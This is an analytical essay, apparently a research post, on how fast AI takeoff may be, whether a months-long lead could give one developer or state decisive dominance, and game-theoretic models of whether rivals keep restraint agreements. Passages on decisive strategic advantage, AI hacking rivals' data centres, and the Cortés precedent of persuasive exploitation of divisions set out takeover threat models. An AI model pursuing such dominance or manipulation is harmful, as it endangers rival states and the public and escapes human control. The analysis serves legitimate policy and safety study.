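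The historical record on disabling rivals' nuclear programmes is not very encouraging. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The same authors' model for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Iran replaced the centrifuges and carried on, and in 2025 Israel bombed its nuclear sites. Governments may hesitate to attack even when they are very worried, and sabotage may only delay an open attack.

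In a ten-week takeoff, a rival government would have only days to discover the project and decide what to do. It could not safely spend a month sabotaging a training run and waiting to see whether that had worked, so it would be tempted to start with missile strikes. A takeoff lasting a year or more would give it time to try covert sabotage first, and would give both governments time to negotiate, which is what Hendrycks and colleagues hope the standoff will lead to.

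Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades. They expect states to accept inspections to avoid sabotage, and eventually to develop superintelligence slowly under international supervision and agree on how to share the benefits. They fear that racing governments might accept a 10 per cent or higher risk of losing control. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt because they think treaties fail without force behind them, but their own strategy would still end in an agreement between rivals.

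## How fast takeoff may be, and whether a lead would decide the outcome

A government is unlikely to risk war to sabotage a rival's AI project unless it thinks the project could soon get far ahead of everyone else. Some people expect AI to advance extremely fast once it can do AI research itself, while others expect a shortage of chips and experiments to slow it down. They also disagree about whether a developer months ahead could dominate the rest.

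### When AI improves its own software

Chip factories take years to build, so the fastest takeoff would probably come from software, meaning better model designs, training methods and data that get more out of the same chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* summarises Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's case that once AI could do all the work of AI research, a company could soon run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Progress would speed up at once, and it might then keep accelerating because better software would make the automated researchers more productive. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new one would take more work.

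Davidson and his colleagues use a number called r to show which effect is stronger. If doubling all the research effort so far makes software efficiency double r times, then each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. By then the AI is also twice as efficient, so it does research twice as fast. The ratio of one doubling time to the last is therefore:

Next doubling time ÷ last doubling time = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

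When r is 1, the two effects cancel out and every doubling takes the same amount of time. When r is 1.5, each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates. When r is 0.7, each takes 1.35 times as long as the last, so progress slows down.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency doubled about every nine months. Suppose automated researchers cut the first doubling to three months.

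| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings (32-fold) | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 times as long | 10 months | 13 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 12 months | 19 months |
| 1 | Equally long | 15 months | 2½ years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 2½ years | 13 years |

With r at 1.5, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 15 months. That is impossible, so r would have to fall as software approached its limits. The formula also assumes that two researchers get twice as much done in a month as one. If they often duplicated each other's work, and doubling their number made research only 41 per cent faster, the ratios for r at 1.5 and 0.7 would be 0.89 and 1.16. Progress would speed up or slow down more gradually, but it would still accelerate only if r was above 1.

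Nobody has observed fully automated research, so estimates of r rely on historical data. If software efficiency doubled three times while research effort doubled twice, for example, r would be 1.5. Forethought reviewed several areas of machine learning and computer science and concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which puts r above 1. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. At 0.4, each doubling would take almost three times as long as the last, and at 3.6 it would take only 0.6 times as long. They put the chance that automated research would compress more than three years of progress into one at about 60 per cent, and the chance that it would compress more than ten at about 20 per cent.

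### Chips, experiments and judgement

Automated researchers would still have to test their ideas, and a thousand times as many researchers would be sharing the same chips. Training a new model can also take months. Forethought accepts that both problems would slow progress but thinks they can be partly overcome. Better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs in the past, so a company could run more of them on its existing chips and finish each one sooner.

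Whether that would be enough depends on how far one input can replace another. Suppose experiments that can't be sped up take a quarter of a research project's time, and AI does everything else ten times as fast. The project then goes about three times as fast, and even infinitely fast AI could only make it four times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues list other possible bottlenecks, including data, chips to run the automated researchers, and human judgement about which ideas are worth trying.

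Cunningham and colleagues show that machines able to design better machines would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that they "unquestionably" would. If the difficulty of finding good ideas rises quickly enough, AI could do all of its own research and still improve more slowly each year. In industries from farming to semiconductors, companies have needed ever more research effort to keep improving at a steady pace. AI differs because the product can do the research, but that doesn't make ideas any easier to find.

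If software progress stalled, AI progress could still speed up later as AI improved chip technology and eventually automated the industries that make chips. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) think these forms of takeoff might start more gradually but could become very fast. They expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company, and an explosion involving the whole chip industry to spread power across many. A takeoff held back by hardware would therefore give rivals more time and probably leave more of them with something to bargain with.

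### What METR found at Anthropic

The best recent evidence on speed comes from METR's review of Anthropic, for which METR had access to internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The review used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, reports that the score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the tests were, this ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

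METR is confident that the extra speed did not come from faster growth in training compute, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It guesses that by October about 80 per cent of the extra speed came from AI. Staff told METR they mostly used AI as an assistant and that it seldom did research entirely by itself. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists some of METR's doubts. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the review and it has little confidence in that conclusion.

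Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish answered that explaining the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable excuse, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

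The acceleration would also have been easy to miss from outside. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone looking only at released models could reasonably see one jump in the spring and otherwise the old pace. The change becomes clear only when one includes models that Anthropic had not released.

Doubling the overall pace of AI progress probably takes far more than twice the research labour. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review, sets out the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve because companies use more computing power and better algorithms. If the two usually contribute equally and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding better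 algorithms takes both researchers and experiments, and if these matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal polls, saying AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR regards these polls as very weak evidence. In March, the median answer from 130 employees was four times, which Anthropic itself thought a little too high, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. If both the polls and Cotra's assumptions are roughly right, AI has already sped up people's work enormously, but limited computing power has kept most of that gain from speeding up AI progress.

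Faster progress does not yet mean that AI can keep accelerating on its own. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that, if staff and computing power stopped growing, each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive to sustain the acceleration. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent per point. Over ten points, research would become about 2.4 times as productive, rather than the four times needed. On these figures, progress would eventually slow without more chips and people, but the gain per point has been rising, and the paper came out in September, before METR's review.

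A document dated 9 November said that Anthropic's newest released model, Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet a threshold in the company's safety policy for AI doubling the pace of progress. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, observes that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is going.

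### Forecasts for 2027 and for 2040

METR's review led the AI Futures Project to move its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human research team without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

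The forecast starts from METR's guess that AI caused 80 per cent of the extra speed, which means AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August even the team's most aggressive model put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 per cent. The team's simpler projections now put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. A fuller model, limited to simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, gives a median of February 2027. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them rely on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic's staff said about themselves. OpenAI's own target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

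The fastest progress would begin with a superhuman researcher, and how long it would then take to reach superintelligence is a separate question. Davidson's simplest model gives about a year from now to superintelligence if software alone can sustain the acceleration. Even under that aggressive assumption, governments would probably have months rather than days to respond.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a slower takeoff. In a debate on 27 November, which Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. The bottlenecks described above could lead to such a future, because if research could speed up only as companies added chips and power stations, takeoff would take years however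 clever the models became.

The two forecasts leave very different amounts of time for diplomacy, though they do not directly contradict each other, since fully automating work is a harder test than automating AI research. Rivals who accepted Erdil's view would also have reason to prepare early, because a one-in-five chance of an explosion within about two years is large for something they could not undo.

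### What six months is worth

If two developers follow the same path six months apart, the difference in capability between them depends on how quickly capability doubles.

| Capability doubles every | A six-month lead means |
|---|---|
| Year | 1.4 times the capability |
| Three months | 4 times |
| Month | 64 times |

The software model gives a similar result without assuming a fixed doubling time. Suppose two developers each need three months for their first doubling, and one starts six months after the other. Thirteen months after the first developer starts, its software would be about 140 times as efficient as the follower's if r is 1.5, but only about twice as efficient if r is 0.7. These figures assume that the follower copies nothing.

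A 64-fold lead in capability does not make a developer 64 times as powerful. If capability means software efficiency, the leader can do the same work with a sixty-fourth of the chips, so a follower with 64 times as many chips could match it. The leader's AI might design a better missile in an afternoon, but a factory would still have to build it and soldiers would have to learn to use it. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI could become extremely good at the narrow tasks of improving AI without improving as much at everything else. A company could then be years ahead on research benchmarks but only slightly ahead in militarily useful abilities.

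Hacking is the fastest way to turn software into power, because an attack needs no factory. A leader that could break into its rivals' data centres might delete their models or slow their research, and so lengthen its lead. Defenders could use AI to find and repair the weaknesses that such attacks exploit, but only if their models were good enough and they had time to install the repairs.

### Decisive advantage in a slow takeoff

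Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one party could dominate even if takeoff lasted for years. For much of history, a 30-year lead in technology was probably not enough to defeat everyone else, but it plausibly was after the industrial revolution, because technology changed much more in 30 years. If progress became another 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of three years to about four months would be equivalent to a 30-year lead after the industrial revolution.

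By this reasoning, a takeoff of several years could be slow enough for negotiation and still leave a follower hopelessly behind. But the argument holds only if technology in general speeds up, including weapons and factories. If AI software improved 100 times as fast while shipyards worked at their usual speed, they would still build only six months' worth of ships in six months. At the doubled pace METR found, the 30 years would shrink only to about 16, even if everything else sped up as much.

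History offers some support to both sides. Britain's steam-powered warships helped it defeat China in the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842, but it won Hong Kong and trading rights rather than control of China. In a later essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo pointed to small European forces that conquered much larger states. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with a few hundred men and brought down the Aztec Empire within about two years, but he depended on tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed many of the defenders. A modest technological lead can apparently decide the outcome when the leader is good at exploiting its opponents' divisions, as an AI company with very persuasive models might be.

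In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether winning the race would let the winner dominate the losers completely. Nuclear weapons are a good reason for doubt. If the loser had 200 warheads and the winner's new technology could stop 95 per cent of them, ten would still get through, and few governments would accept losing ten cities to gain supremacy. The winner would have to find nearly every submarine and mobile launcher, and be sure it could do so without having run a full-scale test.

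Nuclear deterrence protects nuclear states much better than anyone else. Companies have no such deterrent against each other, so a few months' lead might let one developer take most of the market or buy up its competitors. Countries without nuclear weapons or powerful allies would also be exposed. Dominance over every rival government therefore seems considerably less likely than dominance over rival companies, unless superintelligence makes nuclear deterrence fail. A slow takeoff would give a nuclear state time to respond by moving its weapons or building more.

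### How far ahead the leaders are

Estimates of the American lead over China range from three months to more than a year. They may differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's figure of about seven months measures how long ago American models had the abilities that Chinese models have now. It does not show how long China will need to catch up with today's American models.

The time since the leader was at the follower's present level can differ greatly from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level if one side has sped up. Suppose the American leader gains 29 points a year on a capability index, as Anthropic has, while its Chinese follower gains 15, which was Anthropic's earlier pace. If the leader was at the follower's present level seven months ago, it is now 17 points ahead, and the follower will need more than 13 months to gain that many. Trump's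 estimate of at least a year and Epoch's of seven months could then both be right. No one has published the equivalent figures for Chinese companies, so this is only a possibility.

China is further behind in computing power. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This estimate compares single sites, so the gap between the two countries could be larger or smaller.

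Just under four doublings of software efficiency could in principle make up for a 14-fold shortage of chips. Those doublings would take almost three years at the rate since 2019, but less than four months if efficiency doubled every month. American chips are therefore a strong advantage in a slow takeoff. In a fast one, they would matter mainly because they let the leader run more experiments and more automated researchers from the start.

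Theft could make any of these estimates obsolete. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights.

A government could also close a gap by suddenly spending much more. Levin and Maas, in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, took the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme as models. At its peak, each cost about 0.4 per cent of American GDP a year, equivalent to roughly $80 billion in 2020. Money on that scale helps only once researchers can divide the remaining work into parts that many teams can tackle at once. It would have been wasted on an atomic bomb project in 1932, when the basic science was missing. Levin and Maas saw no sign in 2020 that AGI had reached this stage, partly because no AI laboratory had even several billion dollars a year in funding. Anthropic's share offering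 alone has since raised about $81 billion, so investors evidently think that money can now buy progress. A state that agreed might start a crash programme, and no estimate of today's lead allows for that.

The gaps between American companies are probably months too, but there is very little evidence. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's statement in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, so he was estimating his own company's position. Outsiders can compare only released models, but METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October. OpenAI or Google may also have unreleased models, so even the leading company may not know that it is ahead.

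### Measurements that would help

Another year of rapid progress would not by itself show that an intelligence explosion had begun. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains why, using a number like the reproduction number in epidemiology. Gains compound if each improvement leads to more than one equally large improvement in the next generation of models, and fade if it leads to less than one. Progress can be fast without compounding, for example because a company has unusually productive researchers. Gains can also be compounding before anyone notices faster progress, just as an epidemic can grow unseen.

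Companies could narrow the dispute over speed by publishing a few figures. Cunningham and colleagues ask how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside each company, how research spending is divided among people, data and chips, and what share of technical advances AI produced. The clearest test would be to hold staff and chips constant and see whether each doubling of efficiency took less time than the last. If it did, r would be above 1 and forecasts like the AI Futures Project's would look much stronger. If each doubling took longer, even with AI doing most of the research, Erdil's slower course would be more likely. A company could run this test with a single research team, since none would willingly stop buying chips for a year.

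The value of a lead is harder to test, but evaluators could start with hacking. They could have a new model attack a network defended by a model six months older, then repeat the test with more chips or more time to prepare for the defender. If the newer model nearly always won, a short lead would be dangerous even in a takeoff lasting years. If extra chips let the older model keep the attacker out, a developer that was behind could partly protect itself by buying more chips.

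Governments could also track how long rivals take to reproduce each new capability and how long companies take to bring an AI-designed product to mass production. If the leaders doubled their speed and the followers stayed about seven months behind, the followers would have to be speeding up too, perhaps by copying. If moving from design to production still took several years, a developer six months ahead would struggle to arm itself before its rivals had the same designs.

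## Whether rivals would keep the bargain

A front-runner that slows down under an agreement gives up part of its lead and relies on its rivals not to take advantage. A developer might break the agreement because it hopes to win while the others wait, or because it fears that one of them is about to break it. Both motives get stronger as takeoff gets faster, since the winner would be further ahead and the others would have less time to respond.

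### When holding back is the better choice

Sceptics often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, which is the situation in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's first set of scores: racing pays whatever the rival does, though both would rather hold back together. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for RAND, show that this depends on how costly an accident would be. In their model, two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to build AGI receives A and the other receives B. A country that keeps the baseline pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x of being first, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c from the extra danger. When its rival holds back, a country gains by accelerating only if:

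(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose winning is worth 100, coming second is worth 40, and a country that holds back alone has a 30 per cent chance of being first. The left side is then 0.2 × 60 = 12. If the cost is below 12, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 12, each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Game theorists call the second case a stag hunt, after hunters who need each other to catch a stag but can each catch a rabbit alone.

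Fear can still cause a race in a stag hunt. If the rival accelerates, the extra danger exists anyway, and a country that joins in gets the 12 without adding to it. So a country should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is greater than 12 ÷ c.

| Cost of the extra danger | How sure a country must be that its rival will hold back |
|---|---|
| 10 | Racing is better even if it is certain |
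| 15 | 80 per cent |
| 24 | 50 per cent |
| 60 | 20 per cent |

In a fast takeoff, coming second may be worth almost nothing. If its value, B, is 0 instead of 40, the gain from accelerating rises from 12 to 20. With a loss of 24 at stake, a developer would then keep the bargain only if it were at least 83 per cent confident that its rival would too, up from 50 per cent.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post, assumes that the first superintelligence settles the outcome permanently. Under that assumption, the race is a stag hunt if the chance of disaster is greater than the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the harm from disaster. This threshold is 10 per cent for someone who thinks disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50 per cent for someone who thinks the two are equal in size. The harm from losing the race does not change the threshold,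 but it does affect how much confidence each side needs in the other.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) also conclude in *The Manhattan Trap* that rivals have a problem of trust. They point to the same dangers as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, war and loss of control, but derive them from the racers' own assumptions that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. This reasoning should persuade a government that takes both dangers seriously, but one that doubts the danger of losing control may still see a prisoner's dilemma.

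### Cutting corners when a rival is close

Developers usually decide how much testing to skip, rather than choosing between full caution and none. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice, and Bova and colleagues later used the model to study the Windfall Clause. Each team has a capability and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that it avoids a disaster.

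A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by a gap Δ. If the leader picks safety level s, the follower can win only by going just below s − Δ. It therefore compares two values:

Overtaking the leader = s − Δ

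Letting the leader win = s × (1 − e)

The follower does not try to overtake as long as overtaking is worth no more than letting the leader win. This condition simplifies to s ≤ Δ ÷ e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have while still winning, so it chooses s = Δ ÷ e, or s = 1 if Δ ÷ e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, and Bova and colleagues start from it.

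With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader's safety rises to 0.5. The follower then gains nothing by overtaking, because winning would mean cutting its own safety to 0.3, which is worth 0.3 to it, and letting the leader win is worth the same (0.5 × 0.6). If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the follower would do better by overtaking (0.4 against 0.36). The follower can cause this danger without building anything, because the leader lowers its own safety to stay ahead.

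Takeoff speed affects both numbers in the formula. A six-month lead is a larger capability gap when progress is fast, which would let the leader be more careful. But losing a fast race is also worse, so enmity rises. If the gap doubled from 0.2 to 0.4 while enmity rose from 0.4 to 1, safety would fall from 0.5 to 0.4. The danger is greatest when rivals are almost equal in capability. With a gap of 0.02 and enmity of 1, disaster is 98 per cent likely.

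Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and what the teams know. The table applies their formulas to teams whose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| Chance of disaster | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
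| Everyone knows every team's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model, because a team that does not know how close its rivals are has less reason to take risks. It is usually safer for each team to know only its own capability than for everyone to know every team's, but the reverse is true if enmity is low and capability matters little. More teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

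This complicates agreements that depend on openness between rivals. Inspectors who told each company how close the others were might make all of them more reckless. The inspectors could avoid this by reporting only whether each company had followed the rules. However, the model does not include agreements, and a company that could trust its rivals to keep to a limit would have less to fear from learning that they were close.

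In comments reproduced in *Superintelligence 28*, Brundage doubts that safety and speed conflict as simply as the model assumes. Customers may prefer careful companies, and a system that works closely with people may need to be safe to be useful. Companies have commercial reasons to prevent faults that drive customers away, such as deleting users' files. Those reasons are much weaker when a fault harms only outsiders, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

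### Four kinds of race

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, extended this work to states deciding whether to pause. Sinha used its model to criticise Amodei's plan. Each of two states either pauses or races, and the race ends when one of them builds superintelligence. A racing state moves faster, but if it wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that harms both states. Roussel and colleagues based this figure loosely on surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes.

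They find three kinds of race besides Subversion, in which only the front-runner pauses. Both states pause in Safe Harmony, and both race in Preemption. In Trust, both would prefer to pause, but each will race if it expects the other to. The kind of race depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning safely. The table gives the results of their formulas for a winner-takes-all race that the stronger state is fairly sure to win.

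| A catastrophe is this many times as bad as winning is good | Two equal states | One state clearly ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 2.5 | Trust | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| 10 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

Between equals, a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. In the second column, where one state leads, the laggard would have a 12 per cent chance if both paused and 38 per cent if it raced alone. That tempts it to race at levels of danger where the front-runner would rather stop. If a country extends its lead before seeking a pause, inspections may therefore no longer be able to solve the problem. Once a catastrophe looks bad enough, however, a clear lead makes a pause easier, because the front-runner will stop whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to stop too.

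Whether rivals would pause also depends on how much better winning is than losing. Between equal states, a pause becomes possible once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If the loser kept 30 per cent of the value of winning instead of nothing, this threshold would fall to about 0.8. Sinha observes in The New Indian Express that Trump and Bessent speak as if the winner takes everything, which assumes the largest possible advantage from winning and leaves the least room for agreement. A fast takeoff would tend to make the advantage that large. Nuclear deterrence or a binding promise to share benefits would reduce it and make a pause easier.

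Roussel and colleagues find that uncertainty also helps rivals keep the bargain. Doubling their measure of it lowers the threshold between equals from about 1.6 to 0.8. The measure captures how hard the winner is to predict, because one state always wins in their formulas, though they describe it as uncertainty over whether superintelligence is possible. Rivals have less reason to cheat when they are unsure that extra speed would bring victory.

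Leaders act on how dangerous they believe AI to be. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is growing, citing a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures, President Biden's executive order on AI safety and a network of government safety institutes. Trump has since revoked that order, so the trend in Washington is less clear than the preprint suggests. They also acknowledge that leaders may put winning the next election ahead of their country's long-term interest.

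### Whether there will be another round

All of these models have the rivals choose only once. In practice they would deal with each other repeatedly, and a party that cheated today could lose its partners' cooperation tomorrow. Suppose both sides cooperate until one defects and then never cooperate again, a strategy that game theorists call a grim trigger. Each round, a side gets R if both cooperate, P if both defect, and T if it defects against a partner that cooperates. If δ is the chance of another round, the two options are worth:

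Cooperating throughout = R ÷ (1 − δ)

Defecting now = T + δP ÷ (1 − δ)

Cooperation is at least as good as defection if δ is at least (T − R) ÷ (T − P). For example, if T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, the threshold is (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5.

| Chance of another round | Cooperating throughout | Defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 60 | 24 |
| 50 per cent | 6 | 6 |
| 40 per cent | 5 | 5.7 |

A round lasts as long as it takes each side to learn what the other did and respond. If rivals check on each other every three months, a ten-year takeoff has 40 rounds, and the chance that another round will follow averages about 97.5 per cent. A ten-week takeoff would end before the first check. With weekly checks, it would have ten rounds and the average chance would be about 90 per cent, so more frequent checks could partly make up for a faster takeoff.

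The reward for cheating would probably not stay at 5, however. If one defection near the end could win the whole race and were worth 50, the chance of another round needed to sustain cooperation would rise to 47 ÷ 49, or about 96 per cent, so even a 95 per cent chance would not be enough.

Cooperation is also harder to sustain when everyone can foresee the end. If both sides knew that the tenth round was the last, neither would have a reason to cooperate in it, because no punishment could follow. Each would therefore expect the other to defect in the tenth round whatever happened in the ninth, so both would defect in the ninth too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. It does not apply when rivals cannot tell which round will be the last, so a clear sign that takeoff is about to finish could destroy an agreement that had worked for years.

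Abraham and colleagues adapted the repeated game to AGI by giving each round a fixed chance that someone builds it, which ends the game. They find that if this chance is small, cooperation can last as long as both sides gain more each round from mutual restraint than from mutual racing. AI companies may not, since faster progress currently brings them customers and investment. Governments might have to make up the difference, for example by giving those who comply access to chips or markets. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, adds dangers that build up before AGI arrives, such as misuse and the spread of AI to more actors, which could also make restraint more attractive.

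Enforcing a pact with permanent punishment is risky, because one false accusation would start a race that nobody could stop. *To regulate or not* (2019) studies a milder strategy, in which a developer starts safely and then copies its rival's last move. A developer that had cheated could return to the agreement by complying again. In a fast takeoff, the race might end before it could do so, or it might already have won by cheating and have no reason to return.

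### How people behave in races

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a repeated race in pairs. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. Every unsafe choice increased a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

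Participants often chose unsafe development even when the maximum risk was 90 per cent. Neither preregistered hypothesis was supported. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no significant difference, and neither did a person's general attitude to risk. A rival's previous choice mattered much more. In one version of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the rival had made one. People who were behind also took more risks, though the evidence for this was weaker and varied with the method. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed, so the findings need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

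The rules also encouraged racing. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the game, gives the payoffs for each round: 1 each if both players are safe, 2 each if both are unsafe, and 2.4 for the unsafe player and 0.6 for the safe one if they differ. Apart from the setback at the end, two reckless players earned twice as much as two careful ones. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would treat a disaster that both would suffer. Its most useful lesson for rival developers is probably that visible caution by one could make the others more cautious.

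Fernández Domingos and Han's computer model of competing strategies supports this, but only if being unsafe is risky enough. With a maximum risk of 10 per cent, players who are always unsafe do best. At 60 per cent, the best strategy is to start unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90 per cent it is to start safe and then copy the rival.

Players of Intelligence Rising, a game about the future of AI, have made and broken agreements in a more realistic setting. Usually, four teams represent governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 43 games that they and other facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams seldom reached agreements and often broke the ones they did reach. No team delayed deploying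 an AI system for safety.

That is a discouraging record, but the games make cooperation harder than it might be in reality. Players know that the session will end that afternoon, so they face something close to a known last round, and nobody suffers if their imaginary world ends badly. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025), the published version of the study, draws on the facilitators' experience rather than a controlled comparison, so it cannot show whether inspections or a longer game would have changed the result. OpenAI has already done better than the players on one point, by pausing some of its work for safety in September 2026.

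### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that rivals should start collaborating early, before they know who will gain most from it. For example, two companies might agree to split a $100 billion prize equally instead of racing for it with a 10 per cent chance of losing everything. If each has an even chance of winning, racing is worth $45 billion on average and the agreement is worth $50 billion, so both should sign. If one of them later has a 90 per cent chance of winning, racing is worth $81 billion to it on average, and it will refuse to sign.

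Timing also matters for the Windfall Clause. Bova and colleagues find pledges that remove the danger and still benefit every company, but they assume that the companies sign before a clear leader emerges.

*Superintelligence 28*, in its summary of Bostrom's book, notes a problem with early agreement. When the parties know least about who will win, AI still seems too unimportant for anyone to bother with a treaty. Bostrom suggests starting with a common good principle, under which people would develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Almost anyone could sign this, partly because it does not say what a signatory must do. The assistance clause in OpenAI's charter was a more specific early promise.

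A party that signs early may also fail to comply later. The company in the example would gladly have signed at even odds, but once its chances reached 90 per cent, it would lose $31 billion by keeping its word. An early agreement therefore has to create something the eventual leader cannot easily undo, such as a legal duty that courts will enforce or a stake in each rival. If takeoff were slow, courts and partners would have time to hold the leader to its promise.

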